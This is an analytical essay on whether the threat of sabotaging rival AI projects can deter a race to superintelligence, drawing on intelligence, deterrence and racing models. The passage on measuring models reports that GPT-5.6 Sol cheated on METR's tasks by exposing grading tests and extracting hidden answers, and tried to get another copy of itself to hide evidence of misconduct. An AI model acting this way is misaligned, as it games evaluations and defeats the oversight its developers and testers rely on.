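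A short recursion is much harder for an intelligence service to detect than a long one. Suppose the service gets one reading of a rival laboratory each month, and each reading has a one-in-five chance of missing a recursion that is under way. If the errors are independent, the service would almost never miss a six-month recursion entirely. It would miss a two-week recursion 60 per cent of the time, because half would begin and end between readings and a fifth of the rest would be missed by the reading itself.

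Arnold also fears a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, and so decides to attack first. Schelling's analysis suggests a limit to this spiral. In his game, striking first was tempting because it weakened the rival's attack, but disabling a rival's AI data centres would not necessarily disable the hackers and missiles that threaten a state's own data centres. The temptation would be stronger if the rival's best weapons depended on the AI in the data centres being attacked.

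Dispersed AI development gives a rival more to monitor. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing the most advanced models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. Chinese agents may still have an easier job than American ones, because American companies have guarded their secrets poorly and an open society limits what counterintelligence can do. Leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps outsiders, but their laboratories are probably harder to penetrate. Under MAIM, China could therefore be fairly well informed when deciding whether to strike, while the United States could have to guess.

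Espionage can itself cause a crisis. Although the superpowers tolerated some spying during the Cold War, Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that botched missions nearly led to dangerous escalation. An agent who breaks into a laboratory to judge its progress can also steal the model, and the laboratory may not be able to tell whether the agent came to watch, steal or sabotage.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of MAIM argues that model theft supports the scheme. The advantage of superintelligence comes from being far ahead, so stealing a rival's model reduces the danger much as damaging it would. This is true for the thief, but a state that expects to lose every model it builds has good reason to shut spies out, which would leave the striker with worse intelligence.

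Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances could lead to mistaken attacks. They reply that any race to superintelligence would have these dangers, even without MAIM, and that their proposals for talks, inspections and graduated responses would reduce them. This is a fair defence of the talks and inspections but a weaker one of the threat itself, because a government that has planned, announced and rehearsed sabotage may be quicker to act on a false alarm.

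### The false alarm and the missed breakthrough

In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud-computing service. American analysts conclude that China is rushing to build superintelligence, the US government orders sabotage, and China retaliates. In his example of a missed breakthrough, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

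The stakes set the threshold for striking, which affects the risk of both attacking on a false alarm and missing a real bid for dominance. Suppose the striker would lose 100 if a rival gained dominance and 5 from a sabotage campaign and its consequences, and that the sabotage would certainly work. She attacks once she thinks a bid is at least 5 per cent likely. If her initial estimate is 2 per cent and her intelligence is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a bid, an alarm raises her estimate to about 7.5 per cent. She therefore attacks, even though more than nine in ten such alarms are false. She also misses one real bid in five because her intelligence fails to detect it.

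Suppose sabotage might lead to nuclear war, which raises her expected loss from attacking to 50. Her threshold is then 50 per cent. Even intelligence with an accuracy of 0.95 would raise her estimate from 2 per cent to only 28 per cent, so she never attacks, and a rival who understands this has little reason to fear an attack.

Critics of MAIM worry that a government might be too willing to strike or not willing enough. Arnold thinks a frightened government might prefer the risk of retaliation to permanent domination. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Both sets of numbers are invented, but they show why the same poor intelligence could make one government reckless and another passive.

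Scholars also dispute how large the first loss would be. Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a very capable AI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and deliver its weapons in other ways. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so they may attack if they think a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm them, even if they are wrong.

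Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it makes companies and states cut corners on safety and security. For a striker relying on spies, speed without openness would be the worst combination, because the striker would get fewer readings before having to decide.

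### How well outsiders can measure a model

Foreign intelligence services are unlikely to know more about a model than testers the developer has invited, and even those testers sometimes cannot tell how capable it is. METR, an American research organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, access to its raw reasoning and answers to questions about its risks.

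Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would be graded on, and in another it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
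|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an existing Anthropic model, while the highest amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. A foreign analyst with the same test results could therefore report either that little had changed or that OpenAI had leapt ahead.

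Better tests would narrow the range, but long tasks are scarce. By January, METR (2026) had doubled its number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but these still made up only 31 of the 228 tasks in its set.

A red line at recursion may still be useful despite this episode. METR used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise puts the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Testers can evidently rule out an extreme capability without measuring the model precisely. But a foreign intelligence service would have to obtain the company's unpublished scores, and a judgement based on the trend would fail if progress suddenly broke from it, which is the case that worries Arnold.

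AI models may also learn to conceal what they do. Sol reasoned about being tested, and OpenAI had found cases in which it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour. If later models seemed better behaved, METR would worry that they had merely learned to avoid detection, and it says that checking this would require deep access to a company's internal systems. An AI system might therefore mislead both its own developer and the striker, a possibility missing from the deterrence models of secret programmes, in which only the target interferes with the evidence.

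Public information also arrives late. OpenAI showed the US government the capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models before announcing them on 26 June. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released the models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The full system card followed on 9 July. A two-week delay would hardly matter in most arms races, but it would matter during a short period of recursive self-improvement.

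A developer can also use a model for its own research without releasing it, and a recursion would happen inside the laboratory. Released models therefore set only a lower bound on what a developer can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only some public models, and some of those long after release. The evaluation reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* run to September 2026, but the latest on Chinese models dates from June 2025. METR tested those models without help from the companies that developed them, so it could not see what the companies had not released.

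### How a target could become harder to read

| What a rival can watch | What it shows | Why it may mislead | How a target could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their power supply | How much computing is available | The same building can train a dangerous model or run consumer services | Spread the work over many sites, or build underground |
| Purchases of chips | How much computing is planned | A stockpile may be meant for an ordinary cloud service | Divide the chips among many organisations |
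| Algorithms, model designs and data methods | How much the available computing can achieve | An advance leaves no physical trace | Stop publishing and tighten security |
| Released models | The least a developer can do | The developer may be using better ones internally | Delay or restrict their release |
| AI systems doing research in a laboratory | Whether a recursion has begun | Automation grows gradually and is hard to measure | Keep out spies and outside testers |

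Of these methods, tighter laboratory security would probably hamper a rival's intelligence gathering the most, because the best evidence of a recursion is inside the laboratory. Hiding the computing is harder at present, but Wildeford and Delaney think advances in distributed training, which splits work on one model across many sites, could eventually let a state run a project in relative secrecy. An algorithmic improvement could have the same effect by reducing the number of chips needed.

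Disinformation can falsely reassure a rival instead of just leaving it without information. Arnold suggests that China might release misleading evidence, perhaps with the help of AI, to appear further behind than it is. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception more than detection, and so act as a "fog of war machine". Geist finds this comforting for nuclear deterrence, since hidden missiles are hard to destroy, but it would be less comforting for MAIM, which depends on finding a rival's AI project.

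Ma and colleagues' assumption that innocent targets do not disrupt the striker's signal does not fit AI. Companies want to keep their methods from competitors and their models from thieves even if nobody is seeking dominance. If innocent and dangerous projects are equally well hidden, secrecy does not help the striker tell them apart, and if all her signals are noise, an alarm does not change her estimate of the danger.

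Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival who hardens its projects, refuses to negotiate and continues despite milder sabotage would give "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. That combination would be suspicious, but a company might harden its data centres simply because rivals had threatened to attack them. Hardening is therefore as ambiguous as Iran's secrecy after the bombing.

Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want laboratories to adopt the very highest level of security. Weaker security lets rivals see what the laboratories are doing and makes cyberattacks effective enough that rivals need not use missiles, but it also lets spies steal the models. Those who prefer the race should want hardened data centres and distributed training.

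Researchers at RAND favour more protection for AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to make the AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hides, disperses and defends its own. He also wants better intelligence about Chinese progress.

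These aims conflict if both countries pursue them, because each would learn less about the other as the other hid more. Building spare capacity and defending known sites seems safer than concealment, because it would make an attack less likely to succeed without hiding anything from the rival. It would still be dangerous at first, since the rival may want to attack before the defences are ready.

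### Where to draw the line

Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an unmistakable act, the launch of a nuclear weapon, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Wildeford and Delaney describe the problem as "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify an attack. Lonergan objects to the assumption that a state either has or has not developed the capability, and doubts that anyone could define reliable signs that a rival was near the tipping point.

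Hendrycks has proposed a more exact line, which is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI considers this too late, because whoever crossed it might gain a decisive advantage soon afterward. An earlier line would be hard to draw, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research as well, and developers cannot predict exactly how capable their next model will be. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, so an inspection that found it harmless might soon be out of date.

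Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility still restrains it.

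These examples support vagueness about the response. But in both, the victim can see what the other side did, since a blackout or an aircraft in one's airspace is hard to miss. A recursion might leave no such sign. The target would then not know what the striker would tolerate or whether she had noticed anything, and the chance that she hadn't would encourage him to continue.

Transparency could make a finer line possible, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept transparency. MIRI finds this argument circular. The striker can threaten to attack a dangerous project only if she can recognise one, but recognising one requires the transparency that her threat is supposed to secure. She could threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or targets unrelated to AI, but this would be blackmail, which states have reason to resist.

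The problem may be less circular than MIRI suggests, because ordinary espionage could provide enough evidence to begin bargaining. But the bargaining might not produce reliable inspections.

MIRI would instead draw the line earlier, at activities that are easier to watch, such as making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. States would then miss fewer breakthroughs and have more time to respond. The line would also forbid many harmless uses of AI, so its design would produce many false alarms by the standard of Hendrycks and his co-authors, who want to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones.

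### Whether the target would believe the threat

Even a well-informed attacker may be unable to stop a rival's AI project. MIRI notes that developers watch training closely and can restore an earlier saved version of a model if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet probably reached only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected, and AI hardware is spread across different owners and designs. In the wargames that MIRI cites, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but never halted it. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

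An earlier RAND essay by Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argues that giving up an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. If so, the threat of sabotage gives the state little reason not to build. In the payoff table for secret programmes, deterrence depended on an attack leaving the builder worse off than if it had never built.

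Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful without stopping all development. It would apply only to the most dangerous methods, above all a recursion, and a state that avoided those could go on improving its AI. The state would then lose much less through restraint than through sabotage, which restores the difference between the two. But the threat would again depend on good intelligence, because a striker that cannot tell a recursion from ordinary progress cannot reward the target for avoiding one.

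They add that a determined target would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. Mazarr fears that the threat of attack could instead give a state reason to hurry, because reaching superintelligence before its rivals attacked might let it prevent the attack.

Retaliation is another reason for doubt. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might justify a nuclear response, and Wildeford and Delaney think this might deter China from sabotaging American projects. They also worry that the United States might mistake a serious Chinese threat for a bluff. Delaney replies on MAIM's behalf that China could prove its resolve by starting with small attacks and gradually making them more severe.

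Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the threat works even if the target never learns who attacked it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that states can use small attacks to send a message. The engineers at Natanz did not recognise Stuxnet as an attack, and a laboratory might likewise mistake a spoiled training run for an ordinary fault. To communicate a red line, a state would have to reveal that it had attacked and why, and would then face the retaliation that secrecy was meant to avoid.

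Delaney has roughly estimated the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the striker. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three will happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they usefully separate what China can see from what it would do.

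Delaney's 70 per cent takes into account China's beliefs about AI as well as its skill at spying. He writes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will ever lead to superintelligence. Mazarr finds that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. A government with these beliefs could have an excellent source inside an American laboratory and still miss the breakthrough. If it thought the chance of a recursion was one in 1,000, a warning from intelligence with an accuracy of 0.9 would still leave its estimate below 1 per cent.

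## Models and simulations of strikes on AI programmes

Ma and colleagues' model of disrupted intelligence can be applied to AI if its terms are reinterpreted. Building a weapon becomes making a bid for dominance, for example by starting a secret intelligence recursion. The signal accuracy, α, becomes the probability that the striker's intelligence correctly distinguishes such a bid from ordinary AI development. The disruption belief, β, becomes the probability the striker assigns to the target being able to hide a bid. An attack can range from corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre.

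The payoffs also have to keep their old order, which requires two preferences, neither of which is certain with AI. The striker must prefer attacking a real bid to living under a dominant rival, and the target must prefer holding back to making a bid and being attacked.

### Where the disruption model fits AI and where it does not

In the model, the target either builds or does not, whereas AI developers improve their systems a little at a time. Suppose the striker would lose 100 if a rival became dominant and 20 if she went to war, and the rival would reach dominance in ten equal steps. She would attack to stop the whole process once she was 20 per cent sure it was under way. But she loses only 10 from a single step, less than she would lose in a war, so no evidence about that step alone could justify an attack. She has to judge each step by where it might lead, as Israel did at Osirak.

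Gradual progress gives her time to collect more reports. Delaney thinks a jump in capabilities would be surprising, because progress has been fairly steady so far.

The model also assumes that an attack destroys the capability. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which its developer can copy to several sites. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, so the target loses time and computing power but keeps any weights stored elsewhere. With the payoffs from Ma and colleagues, a target who expects to be attacked whether or not he builds prefers to build unless attacks succeed more than 87.5 per cent of the time. An attack on a finished AI model would rarely be that reliable. The striker therefore has a reason to attack before training is complete, when her evidence of a bid is weakest.

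Another limitation is that the striker in the model has no programme of her own, so a target who holds back can live in peace. The United States and China, however, are both developing AI. If the striker continues with her own programme, she may end up dominating a target who holds back, which lowers w1, his payoff from restraint. With the payoffs from Ma and colleagues, an intelligence accuracy of 0.8 and no disruption, he builds in 14 per cent of cases and she attacks in 15 per cent. If her programme lowers w1 from 0.625 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, including the accuracy of her intelligence, he builds in 73 per cent of cases and she attacks in 68 per cent.

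Most of that rise comes from crossing the dividing accuracy, so its size is not very reliable. The direction makes sense, however, because a state that threatens to attack its rival for racing while also racing gives the rival little reason to stop.

Retaliation matters more for AI than it did for Iraq or Syria, because the leading developers are in nuclear-armed states. In the model, the striker's payoff is 0 for living under a dominant rival and w2 for a justified attack, where w2 must be higher than 0. If w2 is 0.75 without retaliation and the payoff for nuclear war is −10, an attack with more than about a 7 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war is worse than domination. The striker then holds back even when she is certain of a bid for dominance, so the accuracy of her intelligence and her suspicion of disruption make no difference.

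That result depends on her thinking that nuclear war is much worse than domination. If she thinks they are equally bad, she attacks when a bid is certain, at almost any risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think that some governments might accept the risk of escalation to avoid a threat to their sovereignty.

Finally, the target in the model is a single actor who knows what he is building. In the United States, private companies lead AI development, and the government may not know everything they are doing. A foreign rival may not care about the distinction between them. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by linking the company's abilities to American state power. A commercial breakthrough could therefore alarm a rival even if the government had made no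 bid for dominance.

### Which predictions survive

The model's most robust finding is that worse intelligence puts innocent projects in greater danger, as long as the striker would rather attack than submit to a dominant rival and the target has a rough idea of how much the striker can see.

Disruption remains a problem, but for a different reason. AI companies hide harmless projects as well as dangerous ones, so every project may look the same from outside. If they do, the striker is no better off than she would be without intelligence, and with the payoffs from Ma and colleagues she attacks 75 per cent of the time, however skilled her spies are.

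The commitment trap also applies to AI programmes, and it may be harder to escape than it was for weapons programmes. A government with no secret AI project cannot easily prove that it would be unable to hide one. To give up the ability to hide one, it would also have to give up the secrecy that its companies rely on for ordinary business.

The sharp boundaries between cautious and aggressive behaviour require both sides to know α and β, so they do not carry over to AI programmes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments are therefore likely to disagree about the balance of power, and both may expect to win a war. It is equally doubtful that better intelligence helps both sides, because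 it may lead the striker to attack more often when only she knows how good her intelligence is.

### The conditions for a preventive attack

RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which grew out of the working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make leaders want a preventive war. It uses a list of political conditions rather than a game-theoretic model. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, how much it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

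The shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack and its cost correspond to s, e and c in the strike threshold c/(e·s). The belief that conflict is inevitable is an additional factor, because it makes peace look temporary. Suppose a war now would cost the striker 30 and a later war, against a stronger rival, would cost her 60. Waiting has an expected cost of 6 if she thinks the later war is 10 per cent likely, and 48 if she thinks it is 80 per cent likely. In the second case she has reason to fight now even if the rival's AI would do her no other harm.

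According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging state can hope to catch up, so it has less reason to attack.

The study considers three scenarios and judges war unlikely in absolute terms, but it finds that a preventive attack is more likely to be aimed at preserving a monopoly on AGI than at preventing one. This finding fits poorly with the MAIM scheme of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), which relies mainly on states that have fallen behind to stop the leader, whereas the study considers the leader the more likely attacker.

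There are plausible reasons for the difference. A state that already has AGI may be able to attack at less risk to itself, and it knows from experience what a successful project looks like. A state that is behind has to attack a stronger rival over a capability it has never seen.

These are the judgements of researchers who worked through scenarios. There is no series of past strikes from which to calculate the probability of a preventive strike on an AI programme. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, which shows that data centres can become targets in a war that has already begun, but this is only weak evidence of whether a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI.

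### Promising not to abuse a lead

A country considering a strike has less to fear from a dominant rival if it believes the rival would leave it alone. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could use restraint to persuade its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival with AI, even if doing so were easy. They call this use of AI "trampling".

The argument has the form of a signalling game, in which one player has private information about itself and acts first to influence the other. The target, here the United States, is restrained or aggressive, depending on how much it would want to trample a rival. It first sends a signal, such as a public promise. The striker sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If the striker does not, the target may gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it then chooses whether to trample the striker.

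A hypothetical example shows why a large sacrifice may not reveal a target's intentions. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to either type of target, and that an aggressive target would gain another 50 by later dominating the striker. A restrained target would give up as much as 20 to show its good intentions, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 70. The striker therefore cannot use a sacrifice of 20 or less to tell the two types apart.

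A penalty that falls only on a target who breaks his promise can work better, because it changes what he will want to do later. Game theorists call this tying hands. Suppose an aggressive target would gain 50 by trampling the striker once he has the advantage. With a penalty of 30, he would still come out 20 ahead, so he can promise restraint and later break his word. With a penalty of 60, he would lose 10, so he keeps his promise. A promise is therefore credible when the penalty for breaking it exceeds what even a highly aggressive target would gain.

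Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties are large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefits. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power may no longer need their cooperation. AI could also make the economy grow so much that a fine that looks enormous today would hardly matter.

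The striker does not need complete reassurance, however. Suppose she would lose 100 if she were trampled and 20 in a preventive war, so she attacks if she thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 per cent. If she is sure that the target will gain a decisive advantage, she holds back only if she is at least 80 per cent confident in his restraint. But if she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that he would be the one to gain it if it is, she puts the chance that he could trample her at only 30 per cent. She then holds back if she is at least one-third confident in his restraint.

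This is why Patell and Guest consider restraint hard to demonstrate in the worst case but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. Also, if the striker expects to catch up eventually, the promise of restraint only has to hold until then.

The prospect of a change of government could still prompt a strike. Suppose again that the striker is certain the target will gain the advantage, and is also certain that its present leaders are restrained. She attacks anyway if she sees a 30 per cent chance that an aggressive government will replace them before the advantage arrives. Patell and Guest add that great power might change the preferences of leaders already in office. One answer is to make trampling difficult or impossible, whoever is in charge, but the methods that might do this best depend partly on technology that does not yet exist.

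Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of restraint is to protect the United States from a very damaging war, though some Americans may see it as a concession to an enemy. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, giving up some of its ability to win a nuclear war.

The target's restraint has an advantage over better intelligence, because it raises the striker's threshold for attacking even when she cannot see his progress. Successful reassurance could therefore prevent mistaken strikes when her intelligence is poor. But it would also make a real bid for dominance safer to attempt, and it would not help a striker who mainly fears that the target will lose control of his AI, since his good intentions would not prevent an accident.

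### Racing to deploy instead of attacking

Economists also use "preemption" to mean investing too early for fear that a rival will get there first, which involves no attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) applies this idea to the race for AGI. In its model, the danger is that each side will deploy an unsafe system to beat the other.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Let V be the value of deploying AGI first, p the probability that the AGI causes a catastrophe, D each state's loss from that catastrophe, and I the cost of deployment. A state that loses the race gets no benefit from AGI but suffers just as much if there is a catastrophe. The state that deploys first can expect

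(1 − p)·V − p·D − I.

If a state waits and its rival deploys, the state expects a payoff of −p·D. The term p·D appears whether the state deploys or waits, so it does not affect the choice. The state deploys whenever (1 − p)·V is greater than I.

With V = 100, p = 0.2, D = 1,000 and I = 10, deploying first is worth −130 and waiting is worth −200, so deploying is better by 70. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad (D = 10,000), the values would be −1,930 and −2,000, and the difference would still be 70.

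Tan's "suicide region" is the range of cases in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so. In this example, a state deploys if V is above 12.5 but expects to gain only if V is above 262.5, so the suicide region lies between those two values. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 512.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

This is the opposite of mutual assured destruction, in which the size of the catastrophe restrains both sides. The superpowers could avoid nuclear war if both held back, but Tan's states do not have that option because each assumes the other will deploy. In Schelling's game of surprise attack, this is like removing the possibility that both sides wait.

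The result depends on the catastrophe cancelling out, which happens only if both sides' systems are equally dangerous. If the rival's system had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 20, waiting would be worth −100 and would be the better choice. Each government may well believe that its own system is safer. A larger catastrophe would then give both of them even more reason to hurry.

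Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a normal pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them ends up developing AGI. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both are more likely to hurry. When the risk is greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable.

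Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that can still choose whether to race, while the countries in Tan's model are already racing and treat the other side's acceleration as given. Which model applies therefore depends largely on whether one country's restraint could still change what the other does.

A more recent model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows for such responses. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the risk is low, but the leader pauses to let safety research catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might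 also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder. If a firm's latest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, it can break an understanding to go slowly and build a lead before its rival can respond. Suppose safety research advances at half the speed of unrestrained AI development and the hidden period lasts six months. A firm that races in secret while its rival limits itself to the pace of safety research gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. This model includes no attacks, but hidden capabilities make a promise of restraint less credible, as disruption does in the model by Ma and colleagues.

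Tan finds that letting rivals reliably monitor each other's research slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side might break out and deploy, less stable. A likely explanation is that a state has less reason to hurry while it sees that its rival is far from AGI, but a strong reason to deploy at once if it sees that the rival is a week away. Tan suggests sharing the benefits of AGI to reduce this danger. In the example above, neither side would gain by deploying first if the winner gave the loser about 44 per cent of the benefits.

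Tan also proposes making developers liable for the harm their systems cause. To close the suicide region in a two-player race, the liability must reach 2D, the combined loss of both sides. Nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe, but Tan argues it could still deter unsafe deployment beforehand.

In Tan's model, states can deploy or wait but cannot attack. Adding an attack makes the size of the catastrophe important again, because a successful strike prevents the catastrophe instead of changing who causes it. In the example with D = 1,000, suppose that a war would lower the striker's payoff by 50 and certainly stop the rival, after which neither side would deploy. Attacking would then yield −50, compared with −130 for deploying first and −200 for waiting. If the war lowered the striker's payoff by 500, the state would deploy instead. Whether belief in a shared catastrophe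 leads to a strike or a reckless race can thus depend on how much war would harm the striker.

### Sabotage as the usual outcome

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes attacks and models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a single prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by acting against the other, although both would prefer to cooperate. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other.

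Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and powerful new weapons that a breakthrough in AGI might make possible. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. This is unexpected for repeated play, which often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a betrayal later. Repetition might not help here if a betrayal could give one side such a large lead that the other could never punish it.

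Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage rare. In Root's basic game, both countries routinely carry out sabotage, and neither gets the benefits of peace. His last version of the game adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others. These dangers can create conditions for cooperation. Root and Tan therefore disagree about whether a shared danger restrains a race, probably again because Root's players can both choose restraint.

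### What participants in exercises recommend

RAND has also put people in the position of a government facing AGI. According to Rich Girven, his team ran 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders took part, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours and an average of 13 to 14 people per session.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of these exercises called "Two Moonshots". The participants' recommendations for the American government depended on how much time they thought it had, which in turn depended on what they understood by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

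This agrees with RAND's study of preventive attack, in which beliefs about the first-mover advantage also have a strong influence. But the participants already held their beliefs, so those who favoured tough policies may also have been more inclined to think that being first would be decisive. The wargames by Schneider and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning cyber capabilities to teams. A similar experiment on AI could give some teams evidence of a lasting first-mover advantage and others evidence that rivals would soon catch up.

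The finding about procedures also matters for mistaken strikes, because review by several agencies is one of the few chances to discover that an alarm is false. A government that thinks it has only days to act would be tempted to skip that review. The exercises cannot show how often a real government would attack. Girven says their purpose is to prepare decision-makers, not to predict what will happen.

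### Why an attack may never come

A government will not fight to prevent a shift in power it does not expect. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If its leaders see AI as a technology that spreads gradually, they have no reason to think their last chance to act is approaching.

The same reasoning creates what Clark describes as a trap for people who warn about AI. Telling leaders how powerful AI might become could make a preventive attack more likely, but leaving them uninformed means hoping that the technology will bring stability by itself. Ignorance would also be unreliable protection against an attack, because a single dramatic demonstration could change leaders' minds when they had little time to think.

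An attack might also achieve little. Copies of the weights would survive, and the target could rebuild its data centres while retaliating against the striker's. RAND's study of preventive attack recommends building dispersed, hardened and duplicated facilities to make this outcome more likely. Rendall and colleagues mention another argument, that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

Nuclear weapons discourage a strike because they make it dangerous to attack a nuclear-armed developer and because they protect a nuclear-armed state that has fallen behind, which reduces its need to attack. Delaney shares Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power, and adds that it would have to do so before the other side noticed and intervened.

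The effect on the striker's decision could be large. In the earlier example, she lost 100 if her rival gained dominance and 20 if she went to war. Suppose she thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would overcome her nuclear deterrent, and that otherwise she would lose nothing. Her expected loss from a successful bid by her rival is then 10, which is less than the 20 she would lose in a war, so she would not attack even if she knew the bid was under way.

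A leader has to trust her own deterrent, however. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A secret cyberattack might also have compromised one side's forces before the confrontation began, leaving that side too confident of winning. The sceptical argument is therefore stronger against a planned attack in peacetime than against one that grows out of a crisis over something else. In such a crisis, leaders might already consider war likely, and attacking the rival's data centres could seem to add little to the harm.

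## Inspection, deliberate leaks and verification as remedies

In the full game by Jelnov and colleagues, a striker who doubts her intelligence can ask the target to allow an inspection. If he has not built the weapon, he can open his facilities to inspectors, who confirm his innocence, and the striker then leaves him alone. His payoff is w1 − c, where w1 is still the value of living in peace without the weapon and c is what he loses by opening his facilities, such as pride or authority over his own supporters.

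Only the target knows his own c. A willing target has a c below w1 − r1, so he would rather open than suffer a mistaken strike. An unwilling target has a higher c and stays closed even if he is certain of an attack.

### When a willing target opens

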